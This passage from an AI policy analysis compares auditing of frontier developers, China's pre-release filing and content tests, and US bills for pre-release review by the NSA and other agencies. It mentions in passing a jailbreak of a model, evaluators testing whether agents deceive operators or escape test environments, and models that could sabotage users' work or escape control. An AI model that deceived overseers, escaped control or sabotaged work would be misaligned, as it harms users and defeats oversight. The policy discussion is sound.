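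Defenders of private auditing argue that auditors have reputations to protect. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that supports AI audits, compares AI auditors with accounting firms and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the fraudulent energy company Enron. The example also supports critics of private auditing, because the risk of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts.

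The FRONTIER Act is designed to discourage lenient audits. An IVO would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. It would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This rule would give an IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing.

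The threat of losing its licence may still be too remote to deter an IVO from leniency. If an IVO earns $10 million a year from Larkspur and an honest but harsh report would create a 30% chance of losing the contract, that report has an expected cost of $3 million in next year's fees. A lenient report adds one percentage point to the chance of a failure that would cost the IVO a licence worth $100 million, for an expected cost of $1 million. On these invented figures, the IVO is financially better off being lenient. The incentive is stronger when it has only a few possible clients and cannot easily replace one.

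*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah lawmakers are considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors. One solution is to make insurers bear the cost of a bad assessment. Another is to keep the auditors but have someone other than the company hire them, which researchers have tested in a different industry.

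### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In Gujarat, a state in western India, certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new audit system, while the rest kept the old one.

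The new system changed several things at once:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so the factory no longer paid them.
3. Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine matter in smoke), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the old system, with the largest cuts among the heaviest polluters.

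Because the researchers assigned factories at random, the new system almost certainly caused these changes. The experiment cannot show which of the four measures mattered most, so a government that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller effect. Gujarat's regulator could also close factories, so the worst polluters had a reason to respond once the regulator knew how much they polluted. In Illinois, an honest audit would expose a developer to a fine of at most $3 million per violation, so it might change behaviour less than the audits in Gujarat did.

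### Applying the remedies to AI developers

Random assignment of auditors is the hardest remedy to transfer to frontier AI. Gujarat had enough auditors to spread across hundreds of factories, and measuring chimney emissions did not expose trade secrets. Few organisations can assess frontier AI, and they need access to developers' secrets. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants government reviews before release, says in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. If three qualified evaluators served six developers, each would have to work for at least two competitors on average. Random assignment could also send a biology specialist to assess a model's hacking ability.

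A government could instead draw evaluators from a small list. It would check each evaluator's skills, security and conflicts of interest, then pick at random among those suited to the developer. An assignment of two or three years would spare developers from explaining their systems to newcomers every few months, though evaluators might grow too friendly with the developer. Illinois's rules on reading documents at the developer's premises would limit leaks under this system as well. California's experts have suggested that the state consider assigning auditors, but neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act provides for assignment.

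Central payment would be easier. Illinois already collects fees from large developers to run its law, so legislators could add the cost of audits to those fees and pay auditors from a fund. If eight developers each needed a $3 million audit, the fund would need $24 million a year. The state would have to set auditors' fees carefully, because an auditor on a low fixed fee could save money by doing less. A fund would only partly help with evaluators like METR, which accepts no payment from developers but still needs them to invite it in. A developer that picks its own evaluator can pass over one that was too critical. Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act would create such a fund.

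Regular re-checks could work well for a compliance audit. A second team could reread a random fifth of the records and check whether it reaches the same findings. Model tests are harder to repeat because developers keep updating their models, so a developer would have to save the version the first team tested. Illinois requires companies to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, but it does not require them to save the tested version, nor does it require anyone to repeat the work.

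The FRONTIER Act comes closer to adopting this remedy. The Commerce Department would supervise IVOs and revoke the licence of any that departed from its approved methods badly enough to impair its work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. Neither measure requires anyone to repeat a random sample of assessments, as the Gujarat researchers did to catch false readings.

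Paying auditors for accuracy carries over only to findings that someone can check. A second team can confirm that Larkspur ran a test or that a model completed a cyberattack, but it cannot measure whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of catastrophe. Two honest IVOs could disagree about that, and paying them to agree would reward whichever answer was conventional.

### Standards and levels of assurance

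Even an auditor with no conflict of interest needs standards to audit against. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI auditors have no equivalent of the standards that accountants use for company accounts. The Transparency Coalition says that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a 2023 framework from NIST, the federal standards institute. It is voluntary and covers AI products and services of every kind. Schruers argues that lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure, and suggests drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

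The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, which is very little time for a field with so few settled methods. Each IVO could then propose its own benchmarks, subject to approval. Fathom values this flexibility, but it could also let developers look for the IVO with the easiest benchmarks. Competition between IVOs would improve testing only if the department rejected weak plans, and the department would need its own specialists to recognise them.

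*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, describes four assurance levels for how much an audit can prove. At the lowest level, auditors have limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. Second-level auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's claims. The top two levels, which are not yet feasible, involve much more continuous checking. The paper proposes the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

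An audit at the lowest level could satisfy the Illinois law. A company could deceive its auditor by withholding an incriminating file, and an auditor who can only read documents on site might never learn that the file existed. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs could reach the second level because they would have access to unredacted records at any time. A clean report would not rule out determined deception under either law.

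Illinois could help readers tell a shallow audit from a deep one with a small change to its law. Auditors must already describe their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. If the state also required them to report the level of assurance they reached, and barred companies from redacting that level, the public would know how much to trust the result.

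## Compulsory submission before release in China and in American bills

Illinois will require one audit a year, regardless of what a developer releases between audits. A stricter kind of law bars developers from releasing a new model until the government has examined it. China has had such a law for public chatbots and image generators since 2023. In November 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would create one for powerful models.

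### How China's filing system works

China issued its Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023. Article 17 covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice means almost any chatbot or image generator open to the public. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. Zou and Zhang's *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* cites a description of China as the first country with detailed, binding rules for some of the most common uses of AI.

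Article 17 closely follows a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts or videos people see. Under that regulation, a company files within ten working days after its service starts. For generative AI, regulators turned nearly the same duty into a check before launch. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, pieced the procedure together in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024:

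1. The company files its algorithm under the older rules, which is largely a formality.
2. If the product is open to the public, the company makes a second and much harder filing. It includes a report on the company's own security assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. The company gives the CAC's provincial office test accounts, so that officials or their contractors can question the model before the public can use it.
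4. If the CAC is unhappy with the answers, the company adjusts the model and the testing starts again.
5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the service can launch, and the company and the regulator stay in contact.

The lawyers sometimes contradicted one another and described a procedure that kept changing, so a company that files today may meet different steps.

Scholars disagree about whether this is a registration or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many companies merely register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model, which amounts to licensing. The interviews support Sheehan. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, because it can always change the model and try again, but that some companies may repeat this process for a long time. Because the CAC can keep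 a service offline until it is satisfied, the system is compulsion rather than a mandate backed by a fine.

By August 2024, 190 models had completed the filing. The total reached 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, including 133 added in September and October, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a simpler registration with local offices, which is open to products that use a model someone else has already filed. Every application must display the name and number of the model it uses.

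The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate. In May 2024, the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed the filing. This share is not a pass rate, because academic institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have tried to offer them to the public.

### What the Chinese tests look for

China's national standard for the assessment took effect on 1 November 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks and suggests tests with numerical pass marks.

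| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers to risky questions, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | It refuses at most 5% |
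| Each type of training data, judged by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Each type of training data, judged by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |

The developer builds the question banks itself. The main bank needs at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each other risk. The developer must update it every month. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, which seems to describe an earlier version, says that developers or agencies of their choice run these tests. The standard is not legally binding, but ChinaTalk treats meeting it as necessary for approval. Meeting it does not guarantee approval, because the authorities then test the model themselves.

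Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern personal rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services like medicine and finance. A developer cannot pass by making its model refuse every political question, because the test includes questions the model should answer about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

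The CAC does not publish its own questions. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* cites a Financial Times report that many of them concern sensitive politics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that passing took months of trial and error.

The 31 risks do not include the ability to build weapons or break into computer networks, or the tendency to escape human control. Instructions for making a nerve agent might count as endangering national security or someone's health. But the suggested tests record a model's answers with its refusal training in place, so they do not measure what the model could do for someone who got past that training.

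The pass mark is also better suited to controlling content than to preventing catastrophes. A model can give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass. A regulator might tolerate that rate for offensive text, but a single accurate answer could be enough for someone trying to make a pathogen.

China could add tests for catastrophic risks to its existing system. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that Chinese regulators have the authority and capacity to enforce something like the EU Code of Practice, because they already enforce content rules that are far more demanding than Western rules on catastrophic risk. The argument is convincing on authority and access to models but weaker on capacity, since officials who can recognise a forbidden opinion may not know how to measure a model's hacking ability.

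### A 30-day review by the National Security Agency

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Gottheimer had been calling for something stronger than voluntary testing since the president's executive order in June. In the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he accepted that Anthropic's handling of Mythos showed good companies cooperating with the government, but said nobody could rely on every company to do so.

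MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. The review would work like this:

1. Before a covered model's first release, or a release after substantial changes, the developer gives the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans.
2. The NSA looks for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
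3. It has 30 days, and can extend the review by another 30.
4. In general, the developer must carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.
5. If the government does not complete the review in time, the developer can release the model anyway.

New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* adds that the NSA would have full access to the model and could use the extension only once.

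If Larkspur, the invented developer, submitted a model on 1 March, the NSA would have until 31 March to finish its review, or until 30 April with the extension. If the NSA had not finished by then, Larkspur could release the model. But if the NSA recommended stronger safeguards on 20 March, Larkspur would have to build them before release, which might take until June. A model can therefore stay off the market for longer than the 60 days the government has to review it.

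In China, a company cannot launch a model until its filing is accepted, so a slow regulator keeps the model offline. Under the American bill, a regulator that misses the deadline can no longer block the release. The deadline protects developers from officials who would rather delay than decide, but it also means that an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through by default. A developer might also try to use up the time by answering questions slowly, so the regulations would need to start the clock only when the NSA has everything it asked for.

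### Two Senate proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, to hand over the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy such a model without taking part, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

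The bill requires developers to take part in the tests before release, but not to pass them. If Larkspur handed over everything and the department found that its model could shut down a hospital network, Larkspur could still release it. The department would report its findings to Congress and recommend further regulation, so the programme partly serves to gather evidence for a later law. Its access requirements are still stricter than those of most other instruments.

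Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a set of principles without bill text on 7 October 2026. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that, under her principles, NIST, the federal standards institute, would set standards for frontier models. The government and outside organisations would then test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. Earlier that year, she co-sponsored a bill with the Republican Todd Young under which NIST's AI centre would only have developed voluntary testing standards.

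A committee aide said government specialists would be best placed to test whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, because this requires national security expertise. The aide said outside evaluators might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. This seems sensible, since organisations like METR and Apollo Research have specialised in studying such behaviour. The framework does not specify how it would be enforced, although the aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties.

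| | Who examines the model | What they look for | What release depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing system | The CAC and its provincial offices | Mainly forbidden content | The CAC accepting the filing |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline |
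| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy | Loss of control, use as a weapon and other serious harms | Taking part in the programme |
| Cantwell's framework | The government and outside organisations | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control | Not yet decided |

Of the three American proposals, the American AI Security Act makes release most clearly conditional on passing an evaluation, but it covers the fewest dangers. Its list does not include deception or loss of control, so a model that tended to sabotage its users' work could pass if it was poor at hacking and knew little about weapons.

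### What a president can do without Congress

Supporters of compulsory review need a new law because existing ones were written for other purposes. Ball and Frazier considered three statutes that a president might use to make developers submit their models. They quickly dismissed two, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would probably reject the stretched readings required.

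The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most promising of the three. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 order to require AI model testing, which President Trump rescinded in 2025. Congress passed the Act so that the government could make private industry produce what national defence needed in an emergency. Three parts of it matter here:

- Title I lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. A safety test of a commercial chatbot is hard to describe as a defence contract.
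- Title III lets the government encourage the production of critical materials with grants and loan guarantees. It could pay a developer for something but does not force one to submit to a test.
- Title VII lets the government gather information from companies, including by inspecting their books, records and property.

Title VII comes closest, because it covers information gathering and an evaluation gathers information. But the government usually uses it to find weak points in the supply chains the country would need in a war. Ball and Frazier describe Title VII as a mixture of supporting provisions that Congress never intended as a source of sweeping power. They conclude that forcing a company to hand over a model does not fit neatly anywhere in the Act.

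Their reading suits their own proposal, which is voluntary, and a court might read Title VII more generously if a president asked only for written test results. Even then, the government could only gather information. It could not hold back a release until the developer had fixed the problems found in testing.

The US government can also stop a model through export controls, as it did on 12 June 2026 with a directive that effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, says another company had found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, and told officials who had not been involved in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had changed to make the model safe.

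A president can therefore apparently take a model off the market but probably cannot require an orderly test beforehand. Sexton argues that this serves the public badly, because a decision that depends on who calls the White House is neither predictable nor clearly about safety. He notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but faced no such order. He wants a mandatory review before release by either CAISI or licensed IVOs. In his view, the FRONTIER Act would not provide one, because it doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

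### Delay and the shortage of testers

Developers would lose sales while they waited. If each day of delay costs Larkspur $1 million, as in the earlier example, a full 60-day review would cost it $60 million. The public would also lose, because hospitals and banks could not use the new model during the review to find weaknesses in their own systems. Sexton acknowledges that developers release frontier models every few months, while an agency like the Food and Drug Administration can take years to reach a decision.

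A statutory deadline answers most of this objection. Sexton also recommends releasing models in tiers, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure, so that a review need not keep them from using a model for protection. Developers could run some of their own final tests during the 30 days, but they could not keep improving the model freely, because a substantial change might require a new review. Some delay is unavoidable if the NSA must examine the same model that customers will use.

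A deadline makes the shortage of testers more serious. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too small to assess models systematically. If a thorough review cost $3 million, the price assumed earlier for Larkspur's audit, that budget would pay for five reviews a year and leave nothing for research or new tests. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would pay for 33 reviews a year if Congress then appropriated the money. Congress has not formally authorised CAISI, so a future administration could reorganise or abolish it fairly easily.

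The American AI Security Act avoids some of these problems by giving the work to the NSA, which has staff with security clearances and long experience of computer networks. But the NSA would need help with biology and has other duties. China's experience suggests that the workload could be a problem. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the harder procedure for high-risk models. The CAC has since processed more than a thousand filings, but reading a chatbot's answers is much easier than finding out whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

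Congress could wait until the testers exist before requiring the tests. There is also a case for requiring the tests first, because agencies rarely get money for duties they don't have. As a compromise, Congress could pass the requirement with a later starting date and fund the agency immediately. Illinois did this in part by collecting fees from developers a year before the first audits.

### Competition at home and abroad

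A large company can spread the cost of a review over billions of dollars in sales and keep selling its older products while it waits. A start-up with one model and six months of cash could run out of money first. Large companies may also help write the rules. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted China's national standard, so they presumably know how to meet it.

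A narrow scope protects small companies best. Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold of 10^26 calculations would exempt almost every start-up. Another option comes from China's two routes, under which a small company that builds on a model already on file only has to register. American regulations could likewise require one review of the underlying model and exempt businesses that use it without changing it much. Neither option helps a new company that wants to train its own frontier model, but such a company already needs hundreds of millions of dollars for computing power, so the review would add comparatively little to its costs.

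Foreign competition worries American politicians more. If American developers have to wait up to 60 days for each release and Chinese developers do not, the Chinese could catch up. Gottheimer replies that the United States can "win the race the right way". Chinese developers also already face a review with no fixed deadline before release in their home market, yet DeepSeek and Alibaba have remained serious competitors.

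That reply is only partly convincing. Bit Wise notes that Chinese companies can launch abroad while they wait for approval at home. An American review might also require companies to remove dangerous capabilities, which the Chinese review does not.

Open-weight models create a further problem because anyone can download and run them. A foreign developer could publish weights without asking the NSA, and the agency would have little power over a company with no business in the United States. A separate bill, Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices, but businesses and criminals could still use them. Compulsory review would therefore delay the spread of dangerous capabilities only for as long as American developers stayed ahead. The delay might give hospitals and power companies enough time to fix their systems, which is also the purpose of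 the voluntary scheme in the June order.

### What a check at release misses

A review triggered by release can come too late, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The Chinese system and the American AI Security Act both have this gap, in the Chinese case because the rules apply to services for the public. Models that a company keeps for its own research could become the most dangerous if they help build their successors.

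Requiring review before a company uses a model internally is difficult because internal use has no clear starting point. Employees may start using an early version during training. Cantwell's continuous testing would cover this period but would require a permanent government presence in private laboratories. A less burdensome option is to require review when a company first lets an internal model act on its own, for example by running code on the company's network. Lawmakers could also leave internal use to embedded evaluators and reserve the NSA's limited time for releases.

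A check at release can also miss weaknesses that people discover later. Someone found the Fable 5 jailbreak after earlier evaluations of the model, and no 30-day review will find every weakness that thousands of users can find. Sexton accepts this and calls a safety clearance "an assessment, not a scientific fact". He wants testing to continue after release and any decision to block or clear a model to be easy to reverse.

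A government could also use the power to hold back a model for purposes other than safety. China uses review before release to control what citizens read. American courts would not allow that so easily, but an administration could still delay models from a company it disliked. The bill gives the NSA a short list of dangers to look for, and the deadline limits how long officials could stall a release. These limits help, but they would not stop officials from making recommendations that a disfavoured company could not carry out. A right to written reasons and a quick appeal, like the hearing in the FRONTIER Act, would be a better safeguard.

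### Prospects after the November elections

The elections made compulsory testing more likely, though still not probable. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, although many may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than dangerous models.

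Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. If President Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would then need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump has insisted that AI testing stay voluntary, so a compulsory scheme probably won't become law unless he changes his mind or an accident is serious enough to split his party.

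Supporters also have to agree on who should do the testing. Gottheimer chose the NSA, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill names the Department of Energy. Cantwell would give the leading role to NIST. So would Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee and has proposed a process for testing and verifying models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

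Congressional committees are also competing for jurisdiction over these choices. The American AI Security Act went to both the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

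Some Republicans are open to outside checks. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until the new Congress, has said he would like a role for "independent judges" of AI safety, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The details are harder to agree on. Lori Trahan may advance her revised FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not yet endorsed the changes.

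Like the FRONTIER Act, the American AI Security Act will expire with the current Congress unless it passes first, which is very unlikely. Crowell & Moring expects any AI legislation in the remaining weeks to restrict chip exports. The new Congress may find it easiest to give CAISI a permanent legal basis and a larger budget, since Obernolte and Trahan's June draft and the Young–Cantwell bill both sought to write the centre into law. Testing would remain voluntary, but the government would start to hire the staff that any compulsory review would need.

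## How companies comply differently from individuals, and what that does to the ladder

The instruments for AI developers seem to line up like the rungs of the vaccination ladder, with voluntary commitments at the bottom and compulsory review before release at the top. But the vaccination ladder relies on claims about the people a policy targets. Anyone who wants to use it for AI developers has to show that these claims also hold for companies:

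1. Coercion reduces people's autonomy, so a government needs a good reason to use it.
2. Partial coverage protects everyone, so a government can tolerate some refusals.
3. Many people refuse because they are afraid or cannot easily get to a clinic, so information and convenience will win them over.
4. Penalties will change the behaviour of most of the others.
5. A government should therefore try milder policies first.

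### What a company loses when a government coerces it

The strongest objection to compulsion is that it can intrude on a person's body, as compulsory vaccination does, and cause fear or humiliation. This objection does not apply to a company, which has no body or feelings. If a government makes Larkspur, the invented developer, hand over a model for testing, the losses fall on people connected with the company. Shareholders may earn less, researchers may have to wait months before anyone uses their work, and employees lose some privacy if evaluators read their internal messages. These losses matter, but they are mostly of money and time, and the people who bear them chose to invest or work there.

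Incorporation gives a company's owners limited liability. If Larkspur causes $50 billion of damage and has only $5 billion, its shareholders lose what they invested and the victims bear the rest. A government that grants this protection can fairly ask for safety checks in return, although it could not attach any condition it liked. This holds even if, as a libertarian could argue, a company is only a group of people acting together who keep their rights when they incorporate.

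Companies also have legal rights, which can block a policy even when the moral objection to it is weak. The US Constitution protects businesses from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a business whose owner had turned them away. They could get one without evidence of a violation by showing that they had chosen the business under a neutral plan. The Court exempts a few closely regulated industries from the warrant requirement, such as mining and firearms sales. In 2015 it refused to add hotels, and it held that a business must have a chance to challenge a demand for its records before it is penalized for refusing. Frontier AI has a much shorter history of regulation than hotels, so a law that lets officials demand a model would be legally safer if developers could quickly challenge the demand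 in court.

Trade secrets have some protection too. Pesticide makers must give the government safety data before they can sell a product, and in 1984 one of them, Monsanto, argued that officials were taking its property by using and disclosing this data. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but held that a company has no claim if it submits data knowing that the law allows disclosure, unless the government promised to keep the data secret. Congress could therefore probably make evaluation a condition of releasing a model, but an agency that promised secrecy and then published a developer's methods might have to pay compensation.

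Free speech rights limit what a government can make a company publish. Courts usually accept requirements to state plain facts, and whether outsiders tested a model is a plain fact. Requirements to state opinions are harder to defend. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that made social media companies report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that a framework stating which catastrophic risks it finds acceptable is also an opinion. Another appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code is a form of speech, so the developer of an open-weight model might challenge a compulsory review as a restraint on publication. It is uncertain how courts would treat model weights, which people don't write or read as they do source code.

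American courts have held since 1906 that companies, unlike individuals, cannot refuse to give evidence that would incriminate them. If Larkspur's internal tests show that it broke the law, officials with a valid order can demand the results. European law does protect business premises. In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France after investigators searched the offices of road-building companies without a judge's permission.

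These rights can change the order of instruments on the ladder. An American court might accept a duty to submit a model for testing more readily than a duty to publish opinions about risk, even though disclosure looks milder than testing.

### Why one untested model matters

Vaccination can protect people who refuse it. R0 is the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a share *v* of the population is immune, that person infects only R0 × (1 − *v*) others. An outbreak dies out when this figure is below 1, which happens once *v* is above 1 − 1/R0. The threshold is 93% for measles, which has an R0 of about 15, and 50% for a disease with an R0 of 2. Above the threshold, one more refusal makes very little difference to anyone else.

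AI testing has no such threshold, because testing Larkspur's model does not make a rival's untested model safer. Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in the next year, and testing, followed by repairs, cuts this to 0.5%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 minus the chance that all five developers avoid one. With no testing, this is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. With four developers tested, it is 1 − (0.995⁴ × 0.98), or 3.9%.

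| Developers tested | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| One | 8.2% |
| Two | 6.8% |
| Three | 5.4% |
| Four | 3.9% |
| All five | 2.5% |

Each additional developer that takes part reduces the total risk by about 1.4 or 1.5 percentage points, and the last reduces it slightly more than the first. When four of the five have taken part, the fifth accounts for about half of the remaining risk, as much as the other four combined. Four out of five is therefore further from success than 80% coverage might be in a vaccination programme.

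The example assumes that the developer who refuses is no more dangerous than the others, but a careless developer may be more likely to refuse. If the holdout has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the total chance of a disaster with the other four tested is 6.9%, about the same as when only two of five equally risky developers take part.

Testing can still help people whom the tested developer never serves. An evaluator who finds a flaw in one model can warn other developers that use the same training method. If hospitals and banks use early access to a tested model to repair their software, that software would also resist attacks by untested models. This indirect protection is probably greatest against hacking. It would do little against a rival's model that escaped its developer's control.

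Free riding also works differently for companies. A parent who refuses the measles vaccine when almost everyone else accepts it still benefits from their immunity. A developer that skips a review while its rivals wait gets a month with less competition, and the public bears the risk. A vaccination law can safely excuse children with medical problems because the children around them are immune. Testing rivals' models doesn't protect the public from an untested one, so a testing law should excuse a developer only if its own models are unlikely to cause a disaster.

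### Why companies refuse

Parents may refuse a vaccine because they have heard that it causes autism, or delay it because the clinic closes before they finish work. A leaflet or an evening appointment might help. Information from the government would not change Larkspur's decision, because the company already knows more about its model than the government does, and its main reasons for refusing an evaluation are lost sales, leaks and the advantage the evaluation would give its competitors.

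Some obstacles resemble poor access to a clinic. A new developer may be unable to find a qualified evaluator, or may have no secure way to let one examine its model. Governments could train evaluators and pay for secure testing sites. These measures would help willing companies comply, but a competitor could still gain a month of extra sales while a company's model is being evaluated.

People within a company also disagree with one another. Larkspur's safety team may want an outside test that its sales team opposes, so the outcome depends partly on who has authority over the release. A government can strengthen the safety team by protecting whistleblowers or by requiring the board to see the evaluator's report. Vaccination policy has no close parallel to these measures, because one or two parents usually make the decision.

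Companies can also respond in ways that few parents can, by helping to write the rules, challenging them in court or leaving the market. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and can capture their regulators. The paper also argues that concentration has an advantage, because officials have fewer companies to watch and those companies have reputations to protect.

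A developer can more credibly threaten to leave a small market than a large one. If Britain accounted for 3% of its sales, the developer might withhold a model there to avoid a costly review. People in Britain could still reach the model through a connection abroad, or be harmed by a disaster that began elsewhere. Few frontier developers could afford to leave the United States or the whole of the EU. A parent cannot easily move abroad to avoid a vaccine, but a developer can leave a small market, so a legal duty that works in a large market can fail in a small one.

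### When skipping a review pays

Companies can calculate whether a fine is worth paying. Suppose a law requires a 30-day review before release and fines developers 3% of their yearly turnover for skipping it. The EU's AI Act sets the same percentage as its maximum fine for general-purpose models, and the first stage in the American AI Security Act also lasts 30 days, but neither law combines the two.

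A fine of 3% of yearly revenue equals about 11 days' revenue (0.03 × 365), so a 50% chance of being fined has an expected cost of about 5.5 days' revenue. A developer that skips the review gains 30 days of sales of its new model. Skipping is therefore profitable if the model would bring in more than about 18% (5.5 ÷ 30) of the company's revenue during those 30 days. For a developer with €10 billion in yearly revenue, the expected fine is €150 million and 30 days' revenue is about €822 million, so the model would have to bring in more than €150 million of that.

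The break-even share changes with the chance of a fine and the length of the review.

| Chance of a fine | 30-day review | 60-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 18.3% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 36.5% | 18.3% |

Larkspur's gain from skipping the review depends on how much extra revenue the new model brings in. If most customers would have paid for the old model during the review, the new one may add much less revenue than its total sales. The company also has to pay for the computing power the new model uses, so its profit from skipping the review is smaller than its extra sales. But a month's delay could cost more than a month's sales if customers sign long contracts with a rival.

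Fast growth weakens the fine because the EU bases its percentage on turnover in the previous financial year. If a company's revenue has tripled since then, a 3% fine equals less than four days of current revenue, and the break-even share for a 30-day review at a 50% chance of being fined falls to about 6%.

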